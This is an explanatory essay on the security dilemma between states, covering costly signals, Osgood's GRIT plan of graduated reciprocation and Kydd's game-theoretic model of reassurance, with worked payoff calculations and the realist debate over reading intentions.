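# Costly signals, graduated reciprocation and reassurance as ways out of a security dilemma

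## Why rivals that want peace still arm, and how a signal can help

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe, so both arm although neither wants to attack. The term comes from the study of international politics, where states must protect themselves because no court or police force stands above them. Scholars have proposed several ways out, two of which try to change what the rivals believe about each other. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed around 1960 that one side announce small concessions and make larger ones as the other side reciprocated. The political scientist Andrew Kydd later used game theory to work out which concessions give real evidence about the side that makes them.

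A state can rarely arm itself without alarming others, as a householder can by putting bars on the windows. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any fleet of that size could also raid a coast, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw only a threat, because a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was meant for use against Britain, but the British often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies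 already were.

### The dilemma as two payoff tables

Suppose two rivals meet once, and each must choose between restraint and arming without seeing the other's choice. A benign actor prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other's restraint, while a hostile actor prefers the reverse. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give the two types the following payoffs, where a higher number is better for the actor named on the left.

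| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actor restrains | 2 | −1 |
| Benign actor arms | 1 | 0 |

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile actor restrains | 1 | −1 |
| Hostile actor arms | 2 | 0 |

Game theorists call the game between two benign actors the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if nobody leaves his post to chase a rabbit. The game between two hostile actors is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A hostile actor always arms, because arming gives it a payoff of 2 instead of 1 if the rival shows restraint, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival arms. A benign actor has a harder choice, because it does better to match whatever its rival does.

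It therefore has to judge how likely the rival is to be benign, a probability that Kydd calls trust and that is written here as *t*. If a benign rival restrains and a hostile one arms, restraint yields 2 with probability *t* and −1 otherwise, for an average of 3*t* − 1. Arming yields 1 with probability *t* and 0 otherwise, for an average of *t*. Restraint is better only if 3*t* − 1 exceeds *t*, which means *t* must be greater than one half.

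Now suppose two benign rivals each put the chance that the other is benign at 40%. Restraint is worth 0.2 to each and arming 0.4, so both arm and end up with 0. Neither made an error of reasoning, but each could have had 2 if they had known each other's type. Trust above one half does not guarantee restraint either, because the calculation assumes that a benign rival will restrain. A benign rival that doubts the other side will arm out of fear, and a government that expects this does best to arm too.

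The figure of one half depends on these payoffs. If an actor that restrains alone loses *L* instead of 1, the required trust becomes *L*/(1 + *L*). A loss of a quarter lowers it to 20%, and a loss of 4 raises it to 80%. Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly, and his comparison of Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars fits the formula. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had revealed itself. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would have been in grave danger by then, so it interfered early and often in other states' affairs.

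Officials sometimes reason this way, though they don't always consider every possible outcome. In a 1903 British army memorandum, W. G. Nicholson discussed whether Britain should build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He considered what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and he favoured building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

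### Reassurance and its neighbours

Reassurance is action meant to raise the other side's trust. In the tables, it changes *t* but not the payoffs. Jervis gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. While offering to withdraw his missiles, Khrushchev stressed to Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew perfectly well it could not successfully attack the United States, so the Americans had no reason to strike first.

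Deterrence works by making an attack less attractive to the attacker. This suits a hostile rival, but it can backfire on a frightened, benign one, because the threat looks like evidence of hostility. Jervis warns that coercion may in the long run convince the other side that it faces an aggressor. Governments easily miss this. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told Senator Tom Connally that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. The two men agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear it, just as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. By that reasoning, a Soviet protest against NATO was proof that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

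Appeasement gives a rival something it wants in order to satisfy it, and this works only if the rival's wants are limited. British leaders in the 1930s thought that Hitler sought to correct limited and legitimate grievances. In Jervis's judgement, their policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but it helped to destroy Europe. Reassurance carries a similar risk, because a concession that calms a benign rival may embolden a hostile one, so the state offering it has to watch how the rival responds.

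A state that disarms unilaterally and all at once may well convince its rival that it wants peace, but it also maximizes *L*, its own loss if it has misjudged the rival. Jervis suggests breaking one large transaction into many small ones, so that each side can check the other at every step and lose little if the other cheats. Osgood and Kydd built different theories on that idea.

### Why words fail

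Benign and hostile actors both gain when a rival shows restraint, so both have reason to say "we mean no harm". Economists call such a statement cheap talk because a hostile sender can make it as easily as a benign one. A listener whose trust stood at 40% has no reason to change it after hearing the statement. Yoder and Haynes point out that a model by Acharya and Ramsay, which seems to support the most pessimistic reading of the security dilemma, allows the players only cheap talk.

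Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, recalls a result by the economists Crawford and Sobel that talk can convey more precise information the more closely the interests of speaker and listener agree. Two hunters who already trust each other can agree on which stag to hunt by talking. Two governments in a security dilemma can rely less on talk, because they do not know whether their interests agree, and that is what the talk would have to establish.

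A costly signal is an act that would harm a hostile sender's interests more than a benign sender's. The more likely benign senders are to make it compared with hostile ones, the more information it carries. Suppose again that trust is 40%, and that nine in ten benign governments would make a certain concession but only three in ten hostile ones would. Of 100 governments, 36 of the 40 benign ones and 18 of the 60 hostile ones would make it. An observer who sees the concession should therefore raise its trust to two thirds, which is enough for restraint under the payoffs above. This example falls between a separating outcome, in which benign and hostile governments act differently and so reveal their type, and a pooling outcome, in which they act alike and reveal nothing. It shows that a signal can justify restraint without proving that the sender is benign.

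### What makes a signal costly

In an earlier book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal gets its meaning from convention, as a diplomatic note does, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is evidence in itself, because observers believe the sender could not easily produce it without having the capability or intention it indicates. What later writers call a costly signal is closer to Jervis's index than to his signal. He also found it puzzling that diplomacy consists largely of gestures that observers ought to discount, such as Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961, which required little sacrifice and barely improved the American military position.

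James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending money now, for example on mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. Fearon's model concerns threats rather than reassurance. In it, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war.

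Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two types of signal differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on the sender keeping its word. The sender bears sunk costs immediately, whatever it does afterward, while the costs of tied hands come later and depend on whether it keeps its word. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Everyday example | Military example |
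|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens | Taking a hard degree of no use in the job, to show an employer one's ability | Building a nuclear base on an ally's soil |
| Tied hands | Later, only if the sender breaks its word | Announcing to all one's friends the day one will stop smoking | Vowing in public to defend an ally, before voters who punish broken vows |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever happens | Signing a five-year lease with no way out, to show that one means to stay | Guarding, staffing and maintaining the base for decades |
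| Reducible cost | Now, and recovered if the sender keeps its word | Packing one's bags before threatening to move out | Evacuating soldiers' families before threatening war |

Real signals usually combine more than one kind of cost. Quek puts the special infrastructure for American nuclear weapons at existing European airbases at 384 million dollars in total, and the upkeep of a single such base at about 260 million dollars a year, so the instalments soon exceed the cost of building. A weakness of instalments is that the sender may stop paying them. Slantchev, writing about military coercion in crises, argues that mobilising troops, Fearon's example of a sunk cost, also ties the sender's hands.

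States can reduce the losses they would suffer in a war, which may explain part of Jervis's puzzle. When Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantánamo. The evacuation did not help the United States win a war, but it reduced the losses Americans would suffer in one. Shortly before Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement, he received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. He received reports of a higher American nuclear alert and an imminent intervention in Cuba at the same time, so how much the hospital report influenced him is unknown.

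All of these examples are threats, which have to show resolve. A promise of restraint has to show benign intent, and a signal's cost alone is not enough to show that. Suppose a rival restrains itself if persuaded and arms otherwise. A benign actor that persuades the rival moves from mutual arming, worth 0, to mutual restraint, worth 2. A hostile actor that persuades the rival moves from mutual arming to successful exploitation, also worth 2. The hostile actor would therefore be willing to burn any sum in public that the benign one would burn to win trust.

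A reassuring signal has to hurt a hostile sender more than a benign one. Giving up weapons that are useful mainly for attack does this, since a state with no plans to attack loses little by it. Restraint does too, because if the rival restrains, an actor that also restrains instead of arming gains 1 if it is benign and loses 1 if it is hostile. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy actors can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

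All four kinds of cost can be designed this way. A state can scrap missiles that it has already paid for, accept a treaty that it would suffer for breaking, pay every year for resident inspectors, or leave something valuable with a neutral party until it has kept its promise.

### The dispute over intentions

Realists, who explain world politics by states' pursuit of power and security, disagree about whether costly signals and other forms of reassurance work between great powers. Offensive realists think they do not. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, argues in an interview, *Conversations in International Relations*, that security competition follows only if one assumes that states can never be certain about each other's intentions. Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, holds that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide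 to its intentions.

Rosato's *International Security* policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, argues that the available signals reveal little about whether a state is peaceful. Great powers seldom make deep arms cuts, because cuts leave them vulnerable. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations proved little, because powerful states could break the rules. Peaceful states may even hide their intentions to deter predators. Even if an observer reads a state's intentions correctly, a new leader or a shift in power could change them.

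Other offensive realists describe what Yoder and Haynes call a "Goldilocks problem". Hostile states also practise restraint when it is safe, so it does not show that a state is benign, and benign states do not dare to practise it when it is dangerous. Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, adds that even if restraint would suit a world of prudent states, the first state to adopt it lives among reckless ones and may be safer seeking more power.

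Defensive realists answer that uncertainty is a matter of degree and that conduct can reduce it. Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on what a state knows about its rival's motives, including what it learns from their dealings. States can show benign motives by holding back their forces or joining institutions. His evidence at the time was that Western Europe and Japan did not ally against the United States, because they were confident that it had no hostile intentions toward them. The example is weak on its own, since American power was so great that resistance might have looked pointless anyway. Glaser replies that Europe would have had the means and the motive to resist if it had thought the United States malign.

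Much of the dispute depends on the size of the loss, *L*. When trust of one half is enough, a state can be uncertain about its rival without having to assume the worst. When a misjudgement means conquest, it nearly does have to, since a loss of 99 raises the required trust to 99%. Yoder and Haynes argue that even then rational states cannot ignore a costly signal, and that the worst-case rule fails as a theory of rational conduct, though it may describe how real leaders think. Rosato's point about future intentions is harder to answer, because a promise made now must still bind a state after it has become far stronger. A single act of restraint does not remove this power-shift problem.

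Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied directly to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2016), and neither side has conceded. Whether a given act of restraint changed the rival's beliefs, and then its policy, is a question of historical fact. Rosato maintains that Washington and Moscow continued to mistrust each other and compete for advantage throughout the end of the Cold War, the case that optimists might most like to cite.

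## Osgood's plan of graduated steps, 1959-1962

Charles Osgood, a professor of psychology and communications at the University of Illinois, studied language before he turned to the arms race. He was known for the semantic differential, a technique for measuring the feelings people attach to words, and he thought that habits of mind like those he found in language distorted how people judged other countries. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, calls one of these habits "psycho-logic". People produce a sentence such as "Tom is tall and strong" faster than "Tom is tall but weak", because the mind handles things more easily when they agree in feeling. In a conflict, this preference turns "we are good" into "they are bad". Sending troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border then seems acceptable when our side does it and outrageous when theirs does.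 In the 1960s, many Americans could hardly believe that the Soviet Union and China, which they saw as two bad countries, had become enemies, and suspected a communist trick.

Osgood also argued that people under stress fall back on their strongest habits, so a frightened government is the least likely to think of a new way out. He blamed much of the mistrust on error, which he hoped the right conduct could correct. In the payoff tables, by contrast, two benign governments could arm without any error of reasoning.

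Osgood modelled his remedy on the arms race. A government that escalates deliberately acts without waiting for agreement, provokes its rival into responding, and raises the stakes gradually. Osgood proposed "an arms race in reverse", which would keep all three features but use each step to lower tension instead of raising it.

### Whom he addressed

Osgood promised Americans victory in the title of his 1959 article for scholars, *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The next year his institute at Illinois issued an 82-page monograph, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), subtitled "a key to initiative in foreign policy". He wrote *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) for general readers. While doodling at a conference in the early 1960s, Osgood noticed that the initials of "graduated reciprocation in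 tension-reduction" spelled GRIT, and he kept the acronym because it suggested the determination and patience that the plan would need.

Osgood also wrote a paper for a group of liberal Democratic congressmen who wanted new ideas on foreign policy. In October 1961 he spoke at Harvard to Tocsin, a student disarmament group. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, he defined an initiative as an activity that is peaceful in itself and gives the other side a model for an equivalent one. He suggested withdrawing from some foreign bases, or altering the American early-warning system so that it would also warn the Soviet Union of an American attack. He added that the government spent far less on developing initiatives than on paying experts to predict their failure.

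Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear arms control, found copies of the 1962 book listed among President Kennedy's papers, one of them a gift from a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan. That does not show that Kennedy read it. Osgood served on an advisory board of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1964 to 1971.

### The rules

The ten rules below follow Osgood's 1983 wording. Bidgood notes that Osgood's 1980 list of ten put much more weight than his earlier criteria on protecting the initiator if the rival cheats, so the plan looked somewhat riskier to readers in 1962.

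Osgood's plan has three rules to keep the initiator safe. First, the initiator must always be able to answer a nuclear attack with unacceptable damage. Osgood thought this nuclear force would let a government take small risks, provided that it kept only the minimum it needed and made clear that it would only strike second. Second, the initiator must be able to meet conventional aggression in proportion, with rough parity wherever the two sides confront each other. Parity can hold at a lower level, so withdrawals should start in the quietest regions and reach the tensest ones later. Third, the risk in each step must depend on how the rival has responded so far. The next steps can be larger if the rival answers in good faith, but otherwise they stay about the same size.

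Four more rules help the rival understand the steps. The initiator declares a complete change of policy at the start and does not mix concessions with threats, because Osgood believed that the impulses aroused by threats and promises cancel each other out. It announces each step in advance and explains it as part of that policy, so that the rival is less likely to be alarmed and can interpret the step when it comes. It carries out each step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything in return. It chooses acts that the rival can verify and cannot easily misread. Osgood hoped that easily checked steps, taken early when little was at stake, would gradually wear down resistance to inspection.

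The last three rules are meant to encourage the rival to respond. In each announcement, the initiator asks the rival to reciprocate but leaves the form to the rival, since an exact demand carries a threat of what will follow if the rival refuses. Steps should vary in subject and place, because repeated steps in one area would weaken the initiator there and leave the rival few ways to respond. The initiator must also continue for a considerable time even if the rival does not respond. Osgood compared this persistence to steady pounding on a nail, and remarked that the idea raised the hackles of most military men.

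Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine that quotes Osgood's 1962 book, lists a requirement missing from the later ten, that the rival should not be able to predict where or when the next step will come until the initiator announces it. Osgood also wrote in the book that the initiator should continue even if events elsewhere raised tension.

### Five steps, three responses

Suppose two nuclear-armed governments, North and South, each keep 100,000 soldiers on their common border. North's leader announces a policy of reducing tension, gives dates for two steps and invites South to respond in any way it likes. In February North lifts its ban on visits by South's scientists. In April it stops air patrols along the quietest stretch of the border. North's next three steps depend on how South responds.

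| Step | South answers | South stays silent | South flies into the unpatrolled area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | North closes a bomber factory and admits South's inspectors | North publishes its medical research on radiation | North resumes patrols there and goes no further |
| Fourth | North withdraws 3,000 soldiers from the quietest stretch | North eases a restriction on trade in farm machinery | North publishes the radiation research |
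| Fifth | North withdraws 10,000 soldiers from the tensest stretch | North withdraws 500 soldiers from the quietest stretch | North eases the trade restriction and leaves its border forces in place |

In the first column, South might free a captured pilot, then close one of its factories, then pull back 3,000 soldiers. Its replies need not be the same kind of step as North's, but each must give North a reason to take a larger risk next time, and South's withdrawals must keep the two armies roughly equal.

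If the other side does not respond, North loses little at first, but twenty withdrawals of 500 soldiers would remove a tenth of its border force. Under the rule on parity, North would have to stop withdrawing troops before then and continue with concessions in science, trade or other areas that would not weaken its defence.

The right-hand column is the hardest to derive from Osgood's rules. Osgood requires North to resist in proportion, but he also warns that threats spoil promises. North therefore resists only where South has intruded and continues with harmless steps elsewhere. This reading of the rules is reasonable, though a nervous government in North's position might well abandon the whole policy.

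### How GRIT differs from tit-for-tat, treaties and disarmament

A player of tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. This works well if both sides start by cooperating, but rivals in an arms race have already stopped cooperating. If two benign governments with the payoffs given earlier both armed last year and both play tit-for-tat, they arm every year and earn 0. If one of them restrains itself once and then returns to copying, each year one restrains while the other arms. Each government alternates between earning −1 and 1, which still averages 0. If the first government instead restrains itself for two years running, as the rule on persistence requires, it earns −1 in the first year. The rival copies its restraint in the second, and both earn 2 from then on.

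The calculation ignores that Osgood's early steps are much smaller than full restraint, which makes it feasible to persist with them. It also assumes that the rival copies the other side's moves. Marc Pilisuk compared announced conciliatory moves with matching in a laboratory arms race, and he reports in Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* that the conciliatory moves did better. Kydd later raised a different objection to strict reciprocity, that it weakens a concession as a signal.

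In negotiated arms control, the sides agree on terms before either acts. Osgood told the Harvard students that negotiation seemed futile while each side's belligerent moves kept confirming the other's image of it as a bogeyman. GRIT was "more like courtship than marriage", with each side watching the other and sometimes leading, sometimes following. It had the same goals as a treaty and might create the momentum that talks lacked.

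The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), thought negotiations might have to come before unilateral steps, because the steps would be more feasible once the two powers were talking. He wanted them to settle limited matters first, such as a pact to cut arms spending by a set amount each year. His view is compatible with Osgood's if a few small steps lead to talks and the talks then allow larger steps. The two views conflict when relations are at their worst, which is when Osgood thought his plan was most needed.

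Horowitz also distinguished initiatives from unilateral disarmament, which he defined as the total and rapid dismantling of a military establishment, or at least of its nuclear arsenal, whatever the opponent does. Advocates of unilateral disarmament expected the other side to follow, and argued that disarming was less dangerous than continuing the arms race. Under Osgood's plan, the initiator keeps its means of retaliation throughout and risks a little at a time. Osgood wanted governments to change how they used their strength, and to make large reductions only if the rival joined in.

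### The objections and Osgood's replies

Opponents often ignored that distinction. In 1962 Doubleday published the congressmen's collection as *The Liberal Papers*. Time's *Nation* section reported that Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, suggested renaming it "Our American Munich", after the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. The Republican national chairman called it a "surrender plan" and told his party to make it a major issue in the coming elections. Several congressmen quickly denied any part in the project. The attack concerned the whole volume, which contained proposals much bolder than Osgood's, such as demilitarising West Germany. Time did single out Osgood's claim that emotion had given Americans an "oversimplified world" of black and white, and replied that the contributors had oversimplified too, by painting both sides in similar shades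 of grey.

The serious worry behind the slogan was that concessions reward an aggressor. Osgood answered it with his first group of rules. Under these rules, a rival that exploits a small step gains only that step, still faces the initiator's intact forces and receives no larger concession. This reply assumes no more about the rival's psychology than deterrence does, and it holds up well against a rival that grabs whatever it can at once.

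A second worry was that the rival would mistake restraint for weakness. Osgood accepted that this could happen if a government opened with a large and sudden concession, since the rival might infer a lack of confidence and become more aggressive. He thought a government could prevent this by starting small, explaining its steps in advance and persisting. He expected a series of deeds to gradually change the rival's view of the initiator where words had failed. His evidence in 1961 was thin. He told the Harvard students that the way each country's editorials portrayed the other had changed markedly after the Soviet Union released airmen from an American RB-47 aircraft and Kennedy repeated that flights by U-2 spy planes had ended.

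That reply depends on an untested claim about psychology, and Osgood's own theory counts against it. If psycho-logic makes people dismiss a quarrel between two enemies as a trick, it should also make them dismiss an enemy's kindness as one. Osgood relied on repeated steps to overcome this habit, but his account of it does not explain how many would be needed or whether they would work at all. Horowitz made a similar point, writing that officials behave irrationally under stress and that there was little to prove a policy of extreme rationality could succeed among them. He also doubted the effect at home, since workers in arms factories might fear for their jobs.

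Other critics could accept that the steps were safe but object that steps this safe are too small to matter. Osgood answered that the steps would grow, because each reply would make it possible to take more risk. He also argued that escalation against a nuclear power carried the greatest risk and that doing nothing left tension dangerously high, whereas with GRIT "the risk comes in small packages". This comparison is fair on safety, but whether small steps would draw a first reply is again a question of psychology. Osgood held that pressure to reciprocate builds as one announced act follows another, and that nothing conciliates an opponent as much as its own voluntary act of reciprocating.

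The size of a step is also a poor guide to what it can prove. A hostile government could welcome foreign scientists and give up almost nothing, so its rival would learn very little from the visits. The two-way warning system that Osgood suggested at Harvard involves no disarmament, but it would deprive a government planning a surprise attack of the surprise, while a government with no such plan would lose almost nothing. By the standard of costly signals, it is a much better step. Osgood asked that initiatives be sincere, graduated and easy to verify, but his ten rules do not require that a hostile government lose more from an initiative than a benign one would.

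Bidgood cites a warning by the scholar Nicholas Wheeler that GRIT has no mechanism to ensure that actors who prove trustworthy on small matters will remain so when the stakes and the temptation to cheat are higher. A hostile rival could return each small step, wait for the initiator to take a large one, and exploit it.

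## Kydd's model of trust built through costly signals

A hostile rival may cooperate at first in order to exploit a larger step later. Andrew Kydd's solution is to make the first step tempting enough that such a rival does better to exploit it at once, and so reveals itself before anything larger is at risk. If the step is also small enough for a benign side to risk, benign rivals will take it and recognise each other. Kydd set out a game with this property in his 2000 article and again in chapter seven of his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, and used it to explain how Gorbachev reassured the West.

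### Two rounds at different stakes

Two actors each know their own type but not the other's, and each puts the same probability *t* on the other being benign. In the first round they choose simultaneously between restraint and arming. Their payoffs are those in the earlier tables multiplied by α, which represents the first-round stakes. If α is 0.5, a benign actor gains 1 instead of 2 from mutual restraint, and loses 0.5 instead of 1 if the rival exploits it. Each side then sees what the other did and revises its trust. In the second and final round they choose again at full stakes. Kydd's own illustration was a trade treaty followed by a security treaty.

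A hostile actor always arms in the second round, because its choice can't affect any later round. It may show restraint in the first, but only to lure a benign rival into restraint in the second, when more is at stake. A benign actor has reason to show restraint in the first round both because it prefers mutual restraint and because it wants its rival to learn that it does.

Yoder and Haynes describe four equilibria of this game, meaning sets of plans from which neither side gains by departing alone. In pooling on cooperation, which occurs when trust is high and the first-round stakes are low, both types show restraint in the first round. Neither side learns anything because both types act alike, but benign actors are trusting enough to continue, and hostile ones then exploit them at full stakes. In pooling on competition, which occurs when trust is low and the first-round stakes are high,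 both types arm in both rounds because a benign actor will not take the risk of restraint. This second equilibrium matches the world that offensive realists describe.

If trust and stakes are both low, benign actors show restraint and hostile ones imitate them some of the time. Hostile actors cannot always imitate, because restraint would then prove nothing and a distrustful rival would arm in the second round. If they never did, restraint would be perfect proof of benign intent, and a single impostor could profit from it. Restraint therefore raises trust but does not prove that an actor is benign. If trust is low and the stakes are intermediate, benign actors show restraint and hostile ones arm. Restraint then shows which actors are benign, and two benign actors can safely cooperate at full stakes.

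The game has a fifth equilibrium, at every level of trust and stakes, in which everybody arms in both rounds because everybody expects it. Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic for two benign actors who trust each other enough to do better, and Yoder and Haynes add that both sides can take restraint in the first round as a cue for how to act in the second. These are reasonable arguments about what sensible players would do, but Kydd's result still shows that benign rivals can recognize each other without guaranteeing it.

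### The size of a credible first step

The numbers that follow come from putting the earlier payoff tables into Kydd's game. They are not his own, and different payoffs would change them.

Suppose benign actors show restraint in the first round, hostile ones arm, and everyone believes what they see. Whether this can last depends on how much each type gains in the second round by showing restraint earlier, compared with what it gives up in the first round.

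Restraint brings benign and hostile actors the same expected gain in the second round, 2*t*, where *t* is the probability that the rival is benign. Restraint convinces a benign rival, so a benign actor gets mutual restraint, worth 2, instead of mutual arming, worth 0. A hostile actor exploits the convinced rival, which is also worth 2 instead of 0. If the rival is hostile, the second round ends in mutual arming whatever happened before, so restraint gains nothing.

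The loss from showing restraint depends on an actor's type. A hostile actor that shows restraint gets α instead of 2α against a benign rival and −α instead of 0 against a hostile one, so it gives up α either way. It therefore refuses to imitate a benign actor when α is at least 2*t*.

A benign actor that shows restraint gets 2α instead of α against a benign rival, a gain of α, but loses α against a hostile one. Its expected loss in the first round is therefore (1 − *t*)α − *t*α = α(1 − 2*t*). It will go first when this loss is no more than 2*t*, so α must be at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). This limit applies only when trust is below one half. Above that, a benign actor expects to gain from the first round itself and needs no further inducement.

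With trust at one third, the expected gain is 0.67. A hostile actor gives up α, so it refuses to imitate once α reaches 0.67. A benign actor gives up only α/3, so it is willing to signal at stakes of up to α = 2. At α = 1, for example, the benign actor gives up 0.33 for a gain of 0.67, while the hostile actor would have to give up 1.

With trust at 10%, the gain is 0.2, so the lower limit on the stakes, α, is 0.20. A benign actor gives up 0.8α, which can't exceed the gain of 0.2, so the stakes can be at most 0.25.

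| Trust | Smallest step a hostile actor won't imitate | Largest step a benign actor will risk | Width of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The upper limit is the lower one divided by 1 − 2*t*. This divisor is less than 1 whenever there is any trust at all, so the upper limit is above the lower one and some credible first step exists. Kydd writes in his book that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the width of the window between the limits is 4*t*²/(1 − 2*t*), so it shrinks roughly with the square of trust. When trust falls from one third to one tenth, the window shrinks to less than a twentieth of its former width.

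When only a narrow range of steps would work, a mediator can easily choose one outside it. Suppose he believes that two governments put each other's chance of being benign at 13%, when they actually put it at 10%. He would look for a step between 0.26 and 0.35, and every step in that range is too dangerous for a benign government whose trust is 10%. This weakens Kydd's claim, in a passage from the book quoted in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026), that if reassurance fails, the natural conclusion is that at least one side was hostile. That may be fair when trust is high, but when trust is very low, two benign governments could fail because they got the size of the step wrong.

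The lower limit falls with trust, so the more suspicious two rivals are, the smaller their first step should be. A hostile actor gains little from imitating restraint when it thinks it is unlikely to face a benign rival it can dupe, so even a modest temptation is enough to expose it. Osgood also wanted rivals to start small, but he set no minimum. In Kydd's game, a step below the lower limit still carries some information. For example, with trust at one third and stakes of 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which hostile actors imitate restraint a quarter of the time. Restraint then raises trust to two thirds, and a benign actor that has seen it shows restraint in the second round three times out of four. Steps closer to zero carry less information, which is the problem with admitting foreign scientists as an opening move.

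The term "costly signal" is slightly misleading here, because the benign actor takes a risk rather than accepting a certain loss. If the rival is also benign, the actor gains in both rounds.

### Why hostile actors must want to exploit

Yoder and Haynes trace the whole result to the premise that both types lose equally when a rival exploits them, because both value their security, but only the hostile type gains from exploiting others. A hostile actor that shows restraint therefore gives up an opportunity that a benign one never wanted. In the calculation above, this is the difference between giving up α and giving up α(1 − 2*t*).

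If a hostile actor has no wish to exploit what is at stake in the first round, it gives up no more by showing restraint than a benign actor does, so no step can distinguish them. This is a practical problem for Kydd's trade treaty. A government that wanted both open trade and its neighbour's territory would keep the treaty honestly, and its neighbour would learn nothing about its intentions on the border. Yoder argues that a state can be compatible with its rival on one issue but not on another, and that a state with hostile aims has strong reason to obscure which issue explains its conduct. Nazi Germany presented its expansion in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans. China's claims in the South China Sea could stem from resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity, and only some of these motives would threaten interests that the United States considers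 vital.

The confusion can also make a compatible state look worse than it is. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over several matters in the Western Hemisphere. Once those were settled in America's favour, their aims on wider questions turned out to be largely compatible. A first round is therefore informative only if it concerns an issue close to the one the receiver is worried about.

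The other half of the premise, equal losses, is just as important. A benign state that has kept smaller forces might lose more from betrayal than a hostile state that has prepared for war. With trust at one third, the window closes once the benign state would lose twice as much as the hostile one. With trust at 10%, it closes at 1.22 times as much. So the premise can be somewhat wrong without much harm when trust is fairly good, but it has to be almost exactly right when trust is low.

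Yoder notes that in models of reassurance the greediest states regularly reveal themselves, because they would rather take what they want now than wait. The danger comes from states that are harder to detect because their hostile aims are moderate and they are patient enough to postpone them.

### Steps that are too cheap or too dangerous

If Kydd's premises hold and trust is above zero, there is always some level of restraint that is risky enough to be convincing but safe enough for a benign actor to try. This is because a benign actor always loses a little less from restraint than a hostile one does. The result contradicts the offensive realists' "Goldilocks problem", the claim that restraint is either too minor to prove anything or too dangerous to try. Yoder and Haynes conclude that the problem is "readily overcome", but players in their laboratory test cooperated much less often than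 the theory predicts.

The objection is stronger as a claim about the steps available to governments. The players in the game do not choose α, which is given. A real government chooses from a short list of possible concessions, which may include nothing between a cultural exchange and giving up half its fleet.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to show that its motives are benign. Other scholars had expected reassurance to be easiest when defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones and have the advantage, because a benign state can then buy only defensive weapons and stay safe. Montgomery replies that hostile states would also buy defensive weapons in those conditions, because they work better, so a benign state would have to make very large concessions to stand out. He concludes that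 a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only if offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. He illustrates this with cases including the Anglo-German naval race.

Montgomery's condition is narrow, and stricter than the one Kydd needs, because Kydd's benign actor endangers itself by an amount it can accept. Montgomery and Kydd therefore disagree partly about how much danger a government will tolerate for the chance of a better relationship. Jervis suggests splitting a large transaction into small ones, which can create a step of the right size where none exists. This works for troops and warheads, which can be divided, but less well for a base or a strait.

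Yoder lists further costs to honest senders. A state that cuts its forces is also weaker against third parties, whom Kydd's two-player game leaves out. Both types bear this cost equally, and it is subtracted from the expected gain of 2*t*. With trust at 10%, nobody will go first if the cost is above 0.2. Arms control agreements have to favour the receiver to signal trustworthiness, because a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself.

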